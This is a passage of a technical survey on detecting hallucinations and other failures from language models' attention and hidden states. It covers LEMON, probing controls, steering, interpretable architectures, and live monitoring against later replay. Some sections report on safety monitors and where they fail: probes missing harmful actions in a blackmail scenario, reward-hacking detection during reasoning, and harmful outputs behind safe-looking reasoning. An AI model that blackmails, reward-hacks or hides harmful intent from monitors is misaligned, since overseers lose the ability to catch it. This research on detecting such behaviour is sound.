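Detectors like these usually need labelled errors to learn from. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), which combines several measurements of the attention weights, lists the cost of labelling as a limitation. Each new model requires new labelling, because a classifier that relies on head 13 of layer 30 in one model can't be expected to work with the same head and layer in another.

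*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention heads in matching positions in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B have little in common. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads. Asked to describe a restaurant from a structured record, both wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday, although the record listed it as closed on Mondays. At the word "Sunday", the correlation between the lookback ratios of matching heads was 0.04. Across 104 words that both models got wrong, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

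This is expected, because the model adds up the outputs of a layer's heads and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their matrices, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so nothing in training ties a particular function to a particular position within the layer. Layers do have an order, but layer 20 of 28 needn't correspond to layer 20 of 40.

To transfer a detector between models, Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same text and fitted a regression that predicts one model's ratios from the other's. A detector trained on Llama-2-7B scored 0.81 on questions answered by the 13-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.93 for a detector trained directly on the larger model.

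### How LEMON ignores the order of heads

LEMON makes matching unnecessary because it applies the same small network to every head's weights before averaging the results over heads and layers. Suppose two heads give a token weights of 0.7 and 0.1, and the small network squares its input. The squares are 0.49 and 0.01, and their average is 0.25 whichever head comes first. If both heads give the token 0.4 instead, the result is 0.16. An averaged attention map would show 0.4 in both cases, so LEMON can detect a difference that is lost when the weights are averaged directly.

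The real network works on a graph. Every eight tokens of the answer form a node, the whole prompt forms one more, and attention weights of at least 0.1 link the nodes. Each node combines information only from earlier nodes, so LEMON can score an answer as the model writes it and get the same scores as in a later replay. The nodes also contain the probabilities the model gave to its own words, so LEMON doesn't rely on attention alone.

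Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested LEMON on 16 models and six datasets, counting RAGTruth's three tasks separately. One dataset covered jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and the others covered hallucinations. In the main hallucination test, they trained on five models and tested on a sixth, leaving out each of the six in turn. The table gives average AUROC scores for the version of LEMON that did best on hallucinations and for versions with parts removed. CHARM, an earlier graph network from *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025), doesn't correct for the order of heads.

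| Detector | AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| CHARM | 0.481 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Lookback Lens, after matching heads | 0.571 |
| Token probability, without training | 0.598 |
| LEMON, sensitive to head order | 0.587 |
| LEMON, probabilities only | 0.645 |
| LEMON, attention without probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

Ignoring head order clearly matters, because the version that doesn't loses over 10 points on a 100-point scale. LEMON beats plain token probability by 9.6 points, but adding attention provides only about half of that gain. A network trained on the probabilities alone already gets the other half. Attention alone does only slightly better than probabilities alone.

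Labelling errors may also be lowering the scores. Three of the six models came with human labels, and on these LEMON averaged 0.73, about 14 points above token probability. A language model labelled the answers from the other three, and there LEMON's lead was only about 5 points. The researchers checked 90 of the machine-labelled answers and found that the labeller often flagged statements the source supported. The models also differ between the two groups, so labelling errors may not explain the whole gap.

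The researchers then applied the trained detectors, unchanged, to ten more models answering questions without a document. LEMON averaged 0.677 and token probability 0.538. Since there was no document to neglect, LEMON must respond to something more general. Each of these tests had at most 100 examples, and token probability did better on one model, Phi-4-mini.

LEMON's advantage is mainly on models whose answers nobody has labelled yet. With ten labelled answers from a new model, a version of LEMON adapted to that model scored 2.2 points higher than a Lookback Lens trained on the same answers. With more labels, the two scored about the same. A score of 0.694 is still modest.

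### Stopping an answer midway

On Llama-2-13B, LEMON added 6 per cent to the time per token, or 8 per cent in its more complex version. Most of the added time went on extracting the attention weights, which requires a slower way of computing attention, and on updating the graph. LEMON's own network added little. These figures come from a single example, and the work grows with the length of the text, so LEMON could add more time on long documents.

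Because the scores are available early, software can stop the model when an error seems likely and deliver only the text before that point. Bar-Shalom and colleagues call this selective generation. Suppose a model would write two answers of 100 tokens each, and the software stops the second after 80. The user gets 90 per cent of the text but only one complete answer. A stricter threshold should remove more errors but will also cut more answers short.

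When Llama-2-13B answered questions, a threshold that let through 90 per cent of the text reduced the share of hallucinated content by more than 43 per cent, and 73 per cent of answers were delivered in full. The researchers plotted the hallucination rate against the share of text delivered for all 18 combinations of model and task. The area under this curve, where lower is better, averaged 8.9 for LEMON and 12.3 for token probability. They didn't compare LEMON with cutting every answer short, which would also reduce errors if most errors come late in an answer.

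Stopping also leaves the user with an unfinished answer. If the software halts the model after "The Tolven Strait Bridge opened in", something else has to supply the date.

### Predicting errors without explaining them

These detectors use attention successfully despite the flaws of attention maps because a classifier can predict errors without identifying their cause. It needs only a pattern that tends to accompany errors, and because it can use a thousand heads, that pattern may not be visible in any attention map.

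A Lookback Lens that uses two heads might have coefficients of 5 and −5, with b = 0. If the heads' ratios are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is σ(5 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.2) = σ(2) = 0.88, so the text is probably supported. Swapping the ratios gives σ(−2) = 0.12. The average ratio is 0.4 in both cases, so a map averaged over heads could look the same for a supported statement and an unsupported one.

The trained detector uses coefficients of both signs. For heads with negative coefficients, more attention to the source counts as evidence of an error, the opposite of how someone looking for the evidence behind a statement would read an attention map. Chuang and colleagues suspect that these heads keep the answer consistent with itself. A detector trained on questions and tested on summaries scored 0.85 with all heads and 0.83 with the 100 heads that had the largest coefficients of either sign, but only 0.75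 with the 100 most positive and 0.74 with the 100 most negative.

LEMON cannot point to evidence because it merges the whole prompt into one node. If it flags "1957", its input does not distinguish the sentence about construction from the sentence about the opening.

The signal can come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computed scores like ReDeEP's inside Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and used them to predict hallucinations in answers by GPT-4.1-mini. Although one model's attention weights can't be a record of how another produced its text, they can still help to show that the text doesn't fit the source.

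Some detectors may work simply because their scores track position in the text. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, studied models that caption photographs and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Such errors tend to come late in a caption. Across six models, an object's position in the caption predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.80, without any information about the image or the model. Two detectors based on attention, one measuring attention to the image and the other to the caption so far, averaged 0.81.

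To test whether these two detectors were responding to position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it earlier in the text. The detectors' scores fell. They then replaced those sentences with text unrelated to the image, which removed the same information but kept the object in about the same position. By comparing the two changes, they attributed 93 per cent of one detector's fall and 98 per cent of the other's to position alone. With a prompt that led to earlier errors, detectors that depended on position did little better than chance. But attention doesn't always just reflect position. On a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the detector that measures attention to the image scored 0.79, compared with 0.74 for position.

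Position can affect the lookback ratio too. If the head in the first example still gives 0.6 of its weight to the source after the model has written 200 tokens, the average weight on the answer falls to 0.4 / 200 = 0.002, and the ratio rises from 0.23 to 0.75. Bar-Shalom and colleagues didn't include a position-only baseline. But the version of LEMON trained only on probabilities could also learn from position, and attention still improved on it by 5 points, so position probably doesn't account for all that attention adds.

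## Does a readable signal show that the model used the information?

A detector can predict errors just by tracking how late a word comes in a caption. Probes raise a similar doubt. Suppose a probe finds "1962" in a hidden state while a model answers a question about the Tolven Strait Bridge. The model may have used that copy of the date, or the date may have reached the answer by another route. It helps to separate three claims about the hidden state:

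| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The date is present | A probe can recover "1962" from the state |
| The state predicts the output | When the probe's result differs between two documents, the answer usually differs too |
| The state causes the output | Changing the date in the state, and nothing else, changes the answer |

An accurate probe is evidence that the information is present in the model's activations, but not that the model used it. Even the evidence of presence needs a control, because the probe may have learned the task by itself.

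### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it fixed, so that "bridge" might always be number 12. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its number. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

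| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is hardly more accurate than the linear probe on real labels but far better at memorising, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer looks better. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

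*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so a probe does best by simply memorising each word's label. This is a fair criticism of the task as a baseline, but it still shows how much a probe can memorise.

### Removing the information

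In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested use directly, by removing a property from BERT's hidden states and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the part of each hidden state that lies along the probe's direction, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. For a direction w of length 1, each removal is

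new h = h − (w·h)w

If h is (2, −1, 0.5) and w is (0.8, −0.6, 0), then w·h is 2.2 and the new state is (0.24, 0.32, 0.5). After the removal, this state and every other have a product of 0 with w, so the probe gives the same output for all of them.

Removing many directions does damage whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions. BERT originally predicted 94 per cent of words correctly:

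| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct without the property | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
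| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from removal. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because it involved removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing dimensions at random did nearly as much damage.

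BERT may still use information about phrases despite these results. Elazar and colleagues removed the information just before the final prediction, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. BERT could also see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, BERT's accuracy was 57.7 per cent before any removal, 56.2 after they removed the phrase-end information and 57.3 after random removal, so BERT may use phrase ends slightly when the word is hidden.

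### Counting the legs of an ostrich

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested all three claims on models that answer questions about images. They used 197 pairs of pictures and asked the same question about both pictures in a pair. One picture was ordinary and the other was edited, such as an ostrich with two legs and an ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same number for both pictures.

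To test whether the true count was present in the model, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, for each layer to recover the count from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. In 49.8 per cent of the edited pictures for which the 3B model gave the familiar number, the probe put more than half its probability on the true count in at least one intermediate layer. For the 7B model, the figure was 62.5 per cent. The researchers trained the probes on unrelated photographs, so the probes could not have memorised the edited pictures. But these percentages are generous, because one layer was enough and the researchers had checked the accuracy of each layer's probe only on photographs.

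Zhou and colleagues tested whether edits that moved the probe's result further towards the new count also moved the model's output further. In layers 12 to 23 of the 3B model's 36 layers, the two shifts were only weakly related, with a slope of 0.12. In layers 24 to 35, the slope was 0.88. In the 7B model and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, the relationship also became strong only in later layers.

The researchers tested causation only in the 3B model, using a form of activation patching. While the model processed an ordinary picture, they replaced the last prompt token's hidden state at one layer with the state from the edited picture. They then measured how much this raised the logit for the new count relative to the old one. Replacing the state in the middle layers had little effect. The average shift was 0.067 at layer 26, 0.223 at layer 27 and 0.301 at the last layer.

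Exchanging the final state always reproduces the result for the edited picture, so the last figure is not a finding about that layer. It does show that the edit's total effect was small, because a shift of 0.301 multiplies the odds of the new count by only about 1.35. The useful result is that layer 26 accounts for 22 per cent of the effect and layer 27 for 74 per cent, with nearly all of the increase coming from layer 27's attention block.

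After an exchange in a middle layer, later layers can still gather information from the ordinary picture because its tokens remain in place. The test therefore shows that the middle-layer state alone isn't enough to change the answer. In the unaltered run, attention in layer 27 may gather the count directly from the picture's tokens, and the copy that the probe found earlier would then contribute little to the answer.

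Zhou and colleagues also blurred the images from 12 benchmarks in seven steps, until object outlines were indistinguishable. 32 per cent of the 3B model's answers stayed the same throughout, as did 29 per cent of the 7B model's and 48 per cent of LLaVA's.

This is weaker evidence than the exchange of states. On questions about whether an object is present, a model that says "no" whenever it can't make out the object would keep all its original "no" answers, even if it had examined the clear pictures properly. The researchers also stress that the unchanged answers were 93.3 per cent accurate on RePOPE, a benchmark of such questions. But those same answers were equally accurate on the clear pictures, where overall accuracy was already 92.7 per cent.

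### Recognising the situation

A probe can also be accurate because it detects the kind of text the model is processing. This matters for monitors meant to warn of a harmful action before the model takes it. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (ICML 2026), Fomin, David and LeVi report three cases where such warnings failed.

In one case, researchers found a direction that perfectly separated the hidden states of a fine-tuned coding model, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, from those of the original model. When they used this direction as an alarm, it never went off, either in 143 contexts just before the model's turn or in 342 cases where the model continued unsafe text that the researchers had started for it.

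In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was given the beginnings of unsafe answers, and probes were trained to predict what it would do next. Probes identified the subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When probes were trained on one subject area and tested on another, five of the six combinations showed no gain.

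The last case used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The directions had sensible meanings, and adding them to the hidden states affected the model's behaviour. But directions for cats, weather, sports and geography also had effects, so the influence was not clearly specific to emotions. In another test, two prompts with the same beginning produced the same hidden states until the prompts diverged. This must be true of any decoder, since its hidden states depend only on the text so far, and it means that no monitor can detect an instruction before it appears in the text.

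These failures don't rule out better probes. But a probe meant to predict actions needs testing on situations where the subject stays the same and the action differs.

### A second model that only reads

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, detect unsupported answers without access to the model that wrote them. A second model, the observer, processes the source, the question and the finished answer without generating any text. They average the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens, and a linear probe turns the average into a probability that the answer contains something unsupported.

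They trained the probe on 15,090 labelled answers from RAGTruth and tested it on 2,700 others. Six models, including GPT-4, wrote the answers. The probe scored between 0.879 and 0.894 with four different observers of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of this performance comes from differences between the six models, whose hallucination rates ranged from 9.3 to 55.8 per cent. When the researchers scored each model's answers separately, the best observer averaged 0.857. Answer length explains little of the result, because comparing only answers of similar length lowered the best score from 0.894 to 0.881. Leaving one of the six models out of the training data changed the scores by about 0.02 at most.

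Asking the observers whether the answer contained anything unsupported worked much worse than the probe, with scores from 0.418 to 0.728. So the hidden states contain information that the observer's verdict doesn't reflect. But part of the gap may arise because the probe was trained on thousands of labeled examples, while the observer got one untested prompt.

As with *InterpDetect*, the signal comes from a model that didn't write the answer, so the probe must be detecting whether the text fits the source. A model that is writing an answer also processes its own words, so a probe on its hidden states could be detecting the same fit. In the Golden Gate Bridge example, the document and the answer both give 1937, so a grounding probe should classify the answer as supported even if the model produced the date entirely from memory.

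However, a model's own hidden states may add information. Rathmayr and colleagues did not train a matching probe on the hidden states of a model that wrote the answers, so we can't tell from their results how much those states would add. Obeso and colleagues' probes lost a little accuracy when applied to another model's text, so the text may not contain the whole signal.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made the matched comparison on a different task. They predicted whether a model would correctly answer a question, without a document, from hidden states at the end of the question. The states came either from that model or from another model that processed the same question. On complete test sets, the model's own states gave little or no advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80 per cent of factual questions, so the questions one model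 found difficult were a good predictor of those another would.

Ashuach and colleagues found that, on questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics. This makes sense if models differ in which facts they remember. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for written reasoning. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little beyond what question difficulty already predicted about success across questions, but they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

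To test whether a hallucination probe detects more than a mismatch between texts, a researcher could train the same probe on another model that reads the same answers. Only a difference between the two probes' results could reflect how the answers were produced. Even that difference would be evidence only that the information is present, not that the model used it.

### Changing the state along the probe's direction

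One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe reads is to add the probe's direction to a hidden state, or remove it, and see whether the output changes. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction for a language reliably changed the language a model wrote in, but removing the direction did not completely erase the original language. A direction can therefore be enough to control an output even if the model also represents that information elsewhere.

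Even when a probe's direction affects the model's output, only part of that direction may be responsible. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model followed instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

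Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. Some of this difference arises because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap shrank, with 12.2 per cent of answers changing for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only features. Most of the changed answers went from "True" to "False", so removing the features biased the model towards "False" and did not make it more honest.

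Correcting a model's mistakes is harder than changing its answers. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases, 144 of which needed urgent attention. The model flagged only 65 of the urgent cases, but a linear probe separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers then pushed the hidden states along a direction that separated the urgent cases the model had caught from those it had missed. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but caused the model to miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

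Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge that it fails to act on. But the probe's score may exaggerate that knowledge, because this probe, too, may rely partly on recognising the situation, such as who wrote the case. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only whether a doctor had written the case would score 0.83.

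A model may use a direction even when adding that direction fails to correct its errors. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) also failed to correct medical errors by adding a direction, but erasing the information lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the model apparently used something along that direction.

Researchers can also train a probe on the results of interventions. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had LLaMA 3.1 8B solve problems with written reasoning. They copied hidden states from the reasoning, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled each state by whether the copy produced the right answer. About 17 per cent of the states did. A linear probe predicted these labels with an average AUROC of 0.84 across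 25 tasks. This probe is closer to a test of cause because its labels record each state's effect on the model's answer.

The researchers then combined the successful and unsuccessful states for each question into a direction, and turned the immediate run's last hidden state towards it before the model began to answer. Accuracy rose from 46 to 85 per cent. Turning the state towards the unsuccessful states lowered accuracy to 9 per cent. But building each direction requires knowing the right answer, and a direction averaged over a whole task gave no improvement. The experiment shows that changing a hidden state can change the model's answer, but it doesn't show what caused the answers the model gave without intervention.

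### Building the readable parts into the model

Another response is to design a model so that its output has to pass through variables people can read. Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, has a module of more than 33,000 labelled concepts between its transformer layers and its output. Each word's logit is then an exact sum:

logit = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + remainder

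As an invented example, the logit for "1962" might be the sum of 0.8 from "bridges", 1.2 from "historical dates" and 2.5 from the remainder. Removing the contribution of "historical dates" would lower the logit by exactly 1.2. There is no such guarantee with an ordinary probe. Steerling was also trained on text with tokens masked at random, so a document with its date masked is a kind of input it had in training. This addresses the problem that deletion tests can give a model unnatural inputs.

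The concept module makes up 4 per cent of the model's parameters. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of less training. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without concepts. Those with concepts did slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with scale.

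The exact sum doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. In Guide Labs' example, a concept called "sports" might also contain hidden information about gender, so its name would be misleading even though its contribution was correct. The design reports the remainder without explaining it, and that remainder could easily include a specific year from one document. The sum also doesn't show why the layers below the module activated a concept.

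Basu and colleagues tested Steerling-8B on their medical cases in March 2026, five months before Guide Labs' paper. Changing hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29. Limiting the changes to the range of values seen when the model caught a hazard helped little, correcting 19 and spoiling 24. Exact control over each logit was evidently not enough to steer a whole written answer reliably.

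Yang (2026) argues in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that models need several readable checkpoints within the computation rather than a single readable layer. In Yang's example, a customer-service system produces an explicit refund amount that someone can check and change before the system pays. The later steps take this amount as their input, so a change to it must affect them.

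Yang's proposal includes no experiments, so how much it would reduce performance is unknown. Yang lists three unsolved problems: building a symbolic vocabulary broad enough for a general model, connecting it to neural networks, and deciding which knowledge belongs in which part. A checkpoint also may not show where its value came from. If one contained "1962", a person could correct the date before the model gave it, but would still have to change the document to find out whether the date came from there.

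## What does reading during generation add to a later replay?

Suppose a model answers that the Tolven Strait Bridge opened in 1957, and nobody is running a probe at the time. Someone can later run the document, the question and the finished answer through the same model and apply the probe then. This replay gives the same hidden states that the model had while writing the answer, apart from rounding. Reading those states during generation therefore doesn't, by itself, reveal more about how the answer came about than reading them in a replay.

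### Why the states are the same

Write h(t, l) for the hidden state of token t after layer l, starting from the token's embedding. Only attention moves information between tokens, and in a decoder it never draws on later ones, so

h(t, l + 1) depends only on h(1, l), h(2, l), …, h(t, l)

Because this holds at every layer, every hidden state of token t depends only on tokens 1 to t. These states are the same whether the text stops at token t, as it does while the model is writing, or continues for another thousand tokens.

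During generation, however, the software caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, so each step processes only the newest token, as *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) explains. A replay processes all the tokens together.

A replay feeds in the tokens the model wrote the first time, such as "1957". Asking the question again might produce "1962" instead, because chat models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities.

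Research on probes often relies on this equivalence. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, had models write their answers first and then collected the hidden states in a single pass over prompt and answer. The equivalence also applies to attention weights, so an attention map drawn during generation would have the same weaknesses as one drawn afterwards.

### Rounding

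Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. In the 16-bit format FP16, the next number after 2,048 is 2,050. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Cached generation and a replay add numbers in different orders. The order can also change with the number of requests a chip processes together.

To measure the effect on probes, Khatri trained 768 of them to classify film reviews and text messages, then compared their classifications between runs with different batch sizes and number formats (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026). At the twentieth generated token, the classification changed in 0.15 per cent of cases where the runs had the same tokens at every position Khatri checked, and in 12.9 per cent of cases where the tokens differed. A replay keeps the text fixed, so the lower figure is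 the relevant one. When the runs used 32-bit numbers and differed only in batch size, none of 201,960 classifications changed. These were easy tasks, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive.

Khatri did not compare cached generation with a replay. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) came closer by comparing generation with and without the cache. In FP16, the two methods produced different text in all 31,500 pairs of runs. But each run continued from its own output, so the large differences reported probably come mostly from the different text. In a smaller test with 32-bit numbers, the two methods always produced the same tokens.

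Rounding also makes it harder to notice that a replay used the wrong model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to compress internal states into small fingerprints for later checking. Fingerprints saved during generation could confirm that a replay reproduced the original states.

### When a replay goes wrong

A replay needs the same weights, including any adapters, and preferably the same number format. It also needs every token of the original context, including system instructions and any written reasoning the user never saw. If someone replays the bridge answer without the document, a probe for unsupported claims will probably flag the date even if the model copied it correctly.

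Some serving systems discard part of the cache to save memory in long conversations. If the software had dropped the entries for the opening date before the model answered, an ordinary replay would put them back. If researchers steered the model by adding a direction to its hidden states, the replay must add the same direction at the same tokens. When nobody recorded such changes, only states saved during generation can show which cache entries and hidden states the model used.

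The argument also assumes that the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in masked words over several steps and can use text on both sides of a word, as *Blockwise SFT for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes. Running the finished text through such a model could give early words hidden states that depend on later words, so an accurate replay would need the intermediate drafts.

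### Time to act and time to test

The main advantage of a live reading is that software can act on it. It can stop the model, as LEMON does, or send it back to the document. The warning can come before or after the model writes a detail. In "The Tolven Strait Bridge opened in 1957", the hidden state at "in" determines the probabilities for the date. A probe there can warn that a mistake is likely, though it can't identify which date the software will pick. A probe on "1957" can score the date, but only once the model has written it. The software could still hold the date back from the user while it checks.

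*LLM-42* (2026) describes a serving system that already has this kind of delay. It replays recently generated tokens through the same model before releasing them to the user, and rolls back if the results disagree. The system does this to make outputs reproducible, but a monitor could use the same delay.

Someone replaying an answer later can't prevent a mistake, but they can see the whole answer, including any sentence in which the model corrects itself. They also have time for causal tests such as ContextCite, whose 32 extra runs per answer are practical for an investigation but not for every sentence of a live chat.

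### Before and after the answer

How much a live monitor can prevent depends on how early the signal appears. Singh asked three models questions about short passages and trained linear probes to predict which answers were wrong. The probes read either the last token of the prompt or the last token of the answer. These are the AUROC scores for English questions:

| Model | Before the answer | After the answer |
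|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.811 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.755 | 0.894 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.771 | 0.837 |

Much of the signal is therefore present before the model has written a word. Some of the later gain may come from how the answers were labeled. Singh counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer, measured by F1, was at least 0.5. If the reference is "1962", the sentence "The Tolven Strait Bridge opened in 1962" scores below 0.3 and counts as a hallucination. A probe at the end of the answer could therefore be partly detecting the answer's length. Mistral, which shows the largest gain, also had the most English answers marked wrong.

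When a model samples its answers at random, a probe on the prompt can't distinguish between the answers it might give. If the model gives "1962" a probability of 0.6 and "1957" a probability of 0.4, the hidden state before the answer is the same whichever it writes, so the probe must give both answers the same score. At best, the probe can estimate how often the model would be right. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) includes probes trained to predict a model's expected success rate on a question.

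A probe's design can matter more than its timing. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) insert a few learned vectors into the model's input to make the hidden states easier for a probe to use. Their method, applied before the answer, did better than an ordinary linear probe applied at the end of the answer in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. However, the inserted vectors change the hidden states, so the method needs a separate run and doesn't read the states that produced the original answer. It also did little better than guessing on two of three datasets it was not trained on.

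### Signals that come and go

A monitor that reads only the start or the end of an answer can miss a signal that changes along the way. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models on mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples, then scored every token of the models' written reasoning. In Llama the score started high and faded, which would suit a monitor that read only the first tokens. In Qwen it rose towards the end, so the same monitor would miss much of the signal. In Falcon the score rose late when only 5 or 10 per cent of the training examples were reward hacking, and was steadier when the share was larger.

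The classifier learned to distinguish a model trained only on reward hacking from one trained only on ordinary examples, without labels for individual tokens. The curves may therefore partly show how easy the fine-tuning is to recognise at each point, whether or not the model is cheating at that point.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tracked probe scores through the reasoning of seven models to predict whether the final response would be harmful or, on maths problems, wrong. Predictions of maths errors were nearly as good after the first 5 per cent of the reasoning as at the end, possibly because the probe mostly detects how hard the problem is. Predictions of harmful responses kept improving as the reasoning went on.

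Single readings were unreliable because the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Taking the maximums across all tokens' hidden states raised the average AUROC for harmful responses from 0.72 to 0.93. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a second classifier on the shape of each curve, including its trend and how much it fluctuated. Where the ordinary probe's AUROC was below 0.70, this classifier added an average of 0.22.

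The hardest cases were those where the written reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful. Both methods caught only about 40 per cent of them at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A monitor of internal states would be most useful in these cases, because anyone who read only the reasoning would miss them.

### The cost of a live reading

Running a probe once per answer adds very little time. In Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues' *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), Llama-2-7B took an average of 4.33 seconds to write an answer, and the five probes tested took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds to process the hidden states of up to 96 tokens at all 32 layers. Running a probe after each of 96 tokens would take about 0.12 to 0.64 seconds, or 3 to 15 per cent of the generation time. A linear probe on one layer would need far less. The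 researchers did not test stopping an answer midway.

Getting the hidden states out of a fast serving system is harder. Such systems save time by recording a fixed sequence of operations for the graphics chip (GPU) and repeating it with little involvement from the main processor. Ordinary monitoring code interrupts this sequence. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, built a library called DMI-Lib that avoids most of the interruption:

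1. The user adds a copy operation at each point in the model that they want to read.
2. During generation, this operation copies the internal state into a reserved area of the GPU's memory, and the model carries on.
3. A separate process moves the copies to the computer's main memory in batches.
4. The software matches each copy to its request and token, then passes it to a database or monitor.

DMI-Lib slowed prepared batches by 0.4 to 6.8 per cent and live serving under moderate load by about 6 per cent. Standard PyTorch hooks, the usual research tool, slowed a comparable batch test by 34 to 60 per cent. If the model produces states faster than the connection to main memory can carry them, DMI-Lib has to slow the model down or skip some requests. A monitor that needs only a probe's score could avoid most of this data transfer by running the probe on the GPU and exporting one number per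 token.

Reading during generation can also change the output slightly. Most of DMI-Lib's copy operations left the output identical to the last bit, but copying queries or keys in a 16-bit format changed the rounding.

### Why attention maps are harder to save

The number of hidden states grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the number of attention weights grows with its square. Each head has n(n + 1)/2 weights for n tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 heads and two bytes per number, a complete record would take:

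| Tokens | Hidden states | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 GB | 1.0 GB |
| 10,000 | 2.6 GB | 102 GB |
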